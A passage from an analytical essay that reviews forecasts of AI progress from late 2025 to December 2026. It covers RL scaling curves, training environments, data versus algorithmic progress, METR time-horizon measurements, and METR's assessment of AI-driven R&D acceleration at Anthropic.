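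R(C) is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B describes how steeply the curve rises. The best recipe had a B of about 2 in one set of comparisons. With that B, the model has made 90% of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid, so further compute adds almost nothing to the pass rate.

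Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000, and the later results closely followed it. They also found that, with one training method, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

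Dropping problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time raised the ceiling when tested alone, but barely changed it within the full recipe. Because each curve assumes fixed training data, the study can't show how much a better collection of problems would raise the ceiling.

Better environments can help in two ways. If they only make RL compute more effective, the gains are modest. On Ord's reading, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about 16 points on AIME, so environments that made RL compute four times as effective would add about ten. If better environments also raise the level at which a model stops improving, a model that had plateaued could start improving again, and the gain could be larger and faster. Companies that keep adding new tasks would get many such gains at different times in different subjects, so overall progress would look fairly smooth.

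### Data progress as algorithmic progress

Greenblatt thought better methods of making environments would perhaps matter more than higher spending. He counted such methods as algorithmic progress because they give a company more or better environments for the same money, and more capability from the same training compute. He thought these gains would carry over less well to models several years later than other algorithmic advances do, presumably because the environments would become too easy or test skills the models already had.

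In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) makes the broader claim that much of the progress credited to "algorithms" comes from better data. Researchers usually use that label for whatever progress more compute doesn't explain. Millidge's example is Qwen3, a 2025 Chinese model that is far better than Meta's Llama 2 of 2023 despite an almost identical design. Millidge acknowledges having no detailed evidence and suggests testing the claim by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

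Patel and a student collaborator, Jerry Han, ran a small version of this experiment for pretraining. They combined model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, they report that better data was worth a 12-fold increase in compute (51% a year) and better designs a 3.7-fold increase (24% a year). The gains were mostly independent, so the new data also helped old designs.

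Patel and Han's experiment probably understates the value of better designs. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the efficiency gains in pretraining to changes whose benefits grow with compute, and Patel and Han's models were too small to show much of that growth. Patel and Han also warn that careful filtering may help large models less. Their experiment provides no direct evidence about RL.

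Still, the result fits Greenblatt's view that the existing trend in AI progress already includes such gains, since better data seems to have long been part of measured algorithmic progress.

### Whether models can learn on the job

In a December 2025 essay, Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is little point in building environments to teach them web browsers and Excel in advance, and that if they won't, AGI isn't close. His example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy, but Patel argues that her work contains many such small judgements, and that building a training process for each would cost more than it saved.

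Patel considers two replies. The first is that companies only need RL to produce an automated AI researcher, which can then work out how to make models learn efficiently. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve this, and notes that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model PowerPoint. The second is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepts this for common tools, but thinks most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company.

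The costs support him on that last point. Suppose a skill takes 1,000 tasks at $200 to $2,000 each, or $200,000 to $2 million in all. That is cheap for spreadsheets, which millions of people use, but far too much for one laboratory's slides. Still, a company could buy spreadsheet environments without having given up on learning on the job, since it may want a product to sell in the meantime.

Patel's two options also leave out Barnett and colleagues' prediction that models will learn how to learn by training on many environments. A reader of the essay suggested that such models could handle new situations by taking notes as they go. On the podcast, Greenblatt described a similar approach, in which environments reward a model for adapting quickly. He thought the best models could learn as much about a large codebase in an hour as a person does in a few weeks, but still fell well short of someone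 with two years' experience. He guessed that earlier models had matched about a day of human learning.

That is one researcher's impression, and other assessments are less favourable. In September 2026, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* judged that what models learn through RL still had fairly limited transfer. If that continued, automating AI research might require environments for most of the work. Patel's objection is therefore stronger against predictions that AI will soon do every job than against Greenblatt's forecast, which mainly concerns software tasks that companies can grade automatically.

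Transfer would most likely also determine whether a jump happens. While transfer remains limited, companies have to add skills a few at a time, and the supply of good tasks determines how fast they can do so. If transfer became much broader, models would also improve at jobs for which nobody had built an environment, and capability could grow faster than spending.

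## What happened between late 2025 and December 2026

By late 2026, the time horizon of the best AI models was doubling about every 110 days, faster than the 170 days Greenblatt had forecast in August 2025. But the pace had been much the same during 2025, so whether progress was above trend depends on which trend one extrapolates.

### The forecast and the measurements

If the horizon had doubled every 170 days from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, it would have reached about six hours by early April 2026. That month Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

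Part of the gap comes from a change of test. In January 2026, METR moved to a new version of its task suite, with more long tasks and without some flawed ones. GPT-5 scored 214 minutes on the new version. Starting from that score, Greenblatt's rate gives 9.6 hours in early April, which is inside the interval for Mythos Preview.

| Model and date | 170-day doubling from 137 min | 170-day doubling from 214 min | 110-day doubling from 214 min | Measured 50% horizon |
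|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 3.6 h | 5.6 h | 7.1 h | about 5 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4.8 h | 7.5 h | 11 h | about 12 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 6.1 h | 9.6 h | 16 h | 16 h or more |
| GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | 16 h | 24 h | 69 h | about a working week |

Opus 4.5 was on Greenblatt's path if one starts from the newer figure, and the next two models were close to the faster path. None of these results is precise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra explains that the interval is so wide because the suite had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few tasks that the model always failed, METR could hardly tell a 15-hour horizon from a 50-hour one.

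On 20 November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The Information reported a time horizon of a working week for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. If a working week means 40 hours, the result is above Greenblatt's path but well below the 110-day path.

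These forecasts are also hard to correct midway. In January, Cotra's median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. She raised her guess to over 100 hours after Opus 4.6 came out, but judging by the November figure, her January range may turn out to have been closer.

The 80% horizon matters more for environments, because Greenblatt had guessed that AI systems would need one of at least 24 hours to build good environments mostly alone. Early in 2026, the highest 80% horizon METR had measured was about 1 hour 10 minutes, not far above the 55 minutes his forecast implied for February. If it then doubled every 110 days, it would have reached about seven hours by late November and would reach 24 hours around mid-2027, roughly a year earlier than he expected.

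One of METR's new tests bears on the same ability, because it asked models to design AI evaluations, which have much the same parts as an RL environment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. But they were presumably judging whether an evaluation would teach them something, and a model might learn from a task that they would reject.

### Greenblatt's revision in April 2026

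Greenblatt changed his forecast well before these later results. In an April 2026 post for Redwood Research, he put the doubling time for 2025 at roughly 3.5 months, down from the 135 days (about 4.4 months) he had estimated in August 2025. Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had performed better than he expected, and Opus 4.6 then did too.

Greenblatt had expected AI progress to be a little slower in 2026 than in 2025, because he thought companies had already made the easy gains from RL and because some of the 2025 progress came from spending more on each task. He now expected 2026 to be faster, partly because he expected a large increase in training compute, probably mostly for pretraining. His probability of full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028 rose from about 15% to about 26%. He gave 30% to a weaker milestone, at which a company would lose less by firing everyone who works on AI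 R&D than by going back to 2020 AI.

The biggest error he admitted concerned easy-to-verify software tasks that need few new ideas. He had expected horizons on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, but now thought they were about 20 times as long and that a ratio of more than 100 was plausible. Twenty times Opus 4.6's 12 hours is 240 hours, or nearly a month and a half of full-time work.

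In his own trials, Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance, then set models to work on two software projects that he thought would take a person between three and 30 years. The models completed what looked to him like three to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. On a difficult AI research task, they made only between a few days and a little over a week of progress, mostly because they were bad at finding ideas and choosing between them.

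METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a similar result on MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with Epoch AI. An agent has to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code, and agents at the time could do this for programs that would take a person weeks. MirrorCode closely resembles the "replication training" that Barnett and colleagues had proposed in 2025, but a high score doesn't show that any company had trained its models that way.

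### Why easily checked tasks went so well

Greenblatt's explanation is that the model can write its own tests and keep improving its work against them. A bad decision shows up as a failed test, so the model can fix it. Once a model recovers from most of its mistakes, a longer project mainly requires more rounds of the same process, and each doubling of the horizon becomes easier than the last. He thought progress on these tasks was already superexponential.

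When a task is easy to check, the company can grade rollouts in training and the model can check its own work while doing the task. Greenblatt separates the two effects by considering tasks that a company can grade but the model cannot easily check for itself. He thinks the drop in performance from fully checkable tasks to these is far larger than the further drop to tasks that are hard for anyone to grade.

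A company can build a good environment for either of the first two kinds of task, so the supply of environments doesn't explain the large gap between them. If he is right, much of the surprise of early 2026 came from what models could do when they had tests to run as they worked, although RL may well have taught them to use tests that way. He based his ranking on his own experience with the models, and nobody has measured the gaps.

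Cotra had suggested a different reason in March. Few projects take a month in the way that fixing one bug takes an hour, because people can usually split a month's work into parts. An AI that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any size, with some copies planning and others carrying out the pieces. She doubted this would fully work, since splitting up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

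The two explanations overlap, because software that is easy to test is often easy to divide. They make different predictions for a long mathematical problem with a checkable answer but no obvious parts, or a long report that divides into chapters but has no test for quality. Greenblatt's trials give his account a little more support, since they suggest that a measurable goal was not enough for the AI research task, which couldn't be done by fixing one failure after another.

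He also observed that models' judgement was improving much more slowly than their general ability to do tasks. He wrote that this might be because judgement comes from pretraining or from RL in the same field, and doesn't carry over well between fields. Pretraining progress was perhaps two to three times slower than overall AI progress. If so, better environments could still improve a model's judgement, but companies would have to build them for each field.

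### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence that progress sped up in 2026 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, using internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewing about 15 employees. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

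The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

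Time horizons suggest an even smaller change. Greenblatt's estimates of 185 days per doubling in 2024 and about 107 in 2025 average roughly 135 days over METR's baseline period. A doubling every 110 days is only about 1.2 times as fast as that average. The horizon figures cover the whole frontier and leave out unreleased models, so they don't contradict METR's result for one company, but they are a reason not to assume that the pace of AI progress had doubled everywhere.

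METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders have to take the 80% estimate largely on trust, though they can debate the 1.9 figure.

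dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the public part of the data and found another pattern that fits well: a single jump when Anthropic moved from its Opus models to the Mythos family, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump of that kind could come from a larger model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone do allow a story with only a jump, but that the unreleased ones rule it out. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Since dprkay's version also has a steeper slope after the jump, the two disagree mainly about how much faster progress became.

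### What a doubling would require

A doubling of overall progress would mean a much larger boost to researchers' work, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI assistance mainly speeds up the part of effective compute that comes from better methods. Write g_s for the growth rate of that part and g_c for the growth rate of training compute. If training compute keeps growing as before, then doubling the total means raising g_s by a factor k such that

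g_c + k·g_s = 2(g_c + g_s), so k = 2 + g_c / g_s

If compute contributed 50% to 100% as much as better methods did, k is between 2.5 and 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration AI caused.

Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, with output proportional to the square root of each, then making discovery two to three times faster with the same computing power takes four to nine times the labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her estimate to about ten. Anthropic's employees had informally reported a 12-fold boost.

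The result is sensitive to the exponent assumed for labour. If it were two thirds instead of a half, the same speed-up would take about three to five times the labour, and if it were one third, 8 to 27 times. The employees' reports are also weak support, because people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which requires a doubling that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July.

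If the boost keeps compounding, Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) agrees that full automation now looks closer but is less sure what would follow. A shortage of computing power for experiments hasn't stopped the acceleration, but it still could.

Greenblatt, who has since moved to METR, had not expected anything this large. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In April he had reasoned that most AI research is either expensive to check or requires judgement, so companies whose models excelled only at easily checked work would soon run into some other limit. The AI Futures Project, which includes Kokotajlo, interprets METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that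 the forecasters now all expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of such AI arriving before 2029.

### Whether better environments were the cause

Taken at face value, METR's figures imply that AI assistance caused most of the speedup in AI progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, everything else together adds about 0.18, or less than a fifth of the old rate. That 0.18 would include the effects of better environments built by people, larger models and every other human improvement.

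AI assistance and better environments can both explain the same progress, because AI labour can be used to build environments. If Anthropic's models spent 2026 writing tasks and graders, the resulting progress would count towards METR's 80% and would also be due to better environments. Greenblatt said in August 2026 that environments had improved partly through heavy use of AI labour. METR saw Anthropic's internal RL data, so it may know more about this than it could publish.

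The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist gives RL itself a larger role. In a November 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. The rate for the frontier as a whole did not double twice, and Anthropic may have got the same gain from large-scale RL a year later than OpenAI.

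This would explain why the acceleration shrinks to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with METR's judgement that AI causes most of the *current* acceleration. The evidence that might settle the disagreement is redacted. Even if nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's late gain could just as easily have come from more RL compute or better training methods as from better environments.

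WeirdML V2 was the only measure in Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis that showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, without outside tools, and recent RL has not concentrated on this kind of work. The result is roughly what one would expect if progress depended on having suitable environments, but Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change.

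METR's November tests found a similar split: models were strong at coding but weaker than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Greenblatt's account of models checking their own work also predicts this split, so the test results can't show that better environments caused it. No AI company has published a direct comparison of old and new environments.

### The September claims

The narrow claim in Greenblatt's September 2025 post for Redwood Research has held up so far, since no sudden leap can be traced to better environments. A commenter on his August post there thought easy gains from RL had already produced a doubling time of about four months, and that more such gains would sustain that pace without another acceleration. For time horizons, this was a better forecast than Greenblatt's doubling time of 170 days.

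His broader expectation of a reasonably steady rate of progress was less accurate, at least for Anthropic. He had thought AI might begin to speed up research substantially once models could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. METR found a large speed-up when models could probably still do only hours-long tasks at that reliability. He was wrong more about how capable models had to be to help researchers than about what better environments would do.

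The premise of Greenblatt's September argument remains untested, because public data still aren't enough to determine how much of the progress in 2024 and 2025 came from better environments. OpenAI also hasn't shown how much its Olympiad advance contributed to later models, so outsiders can't check Greenblatt's low estimate of its value.
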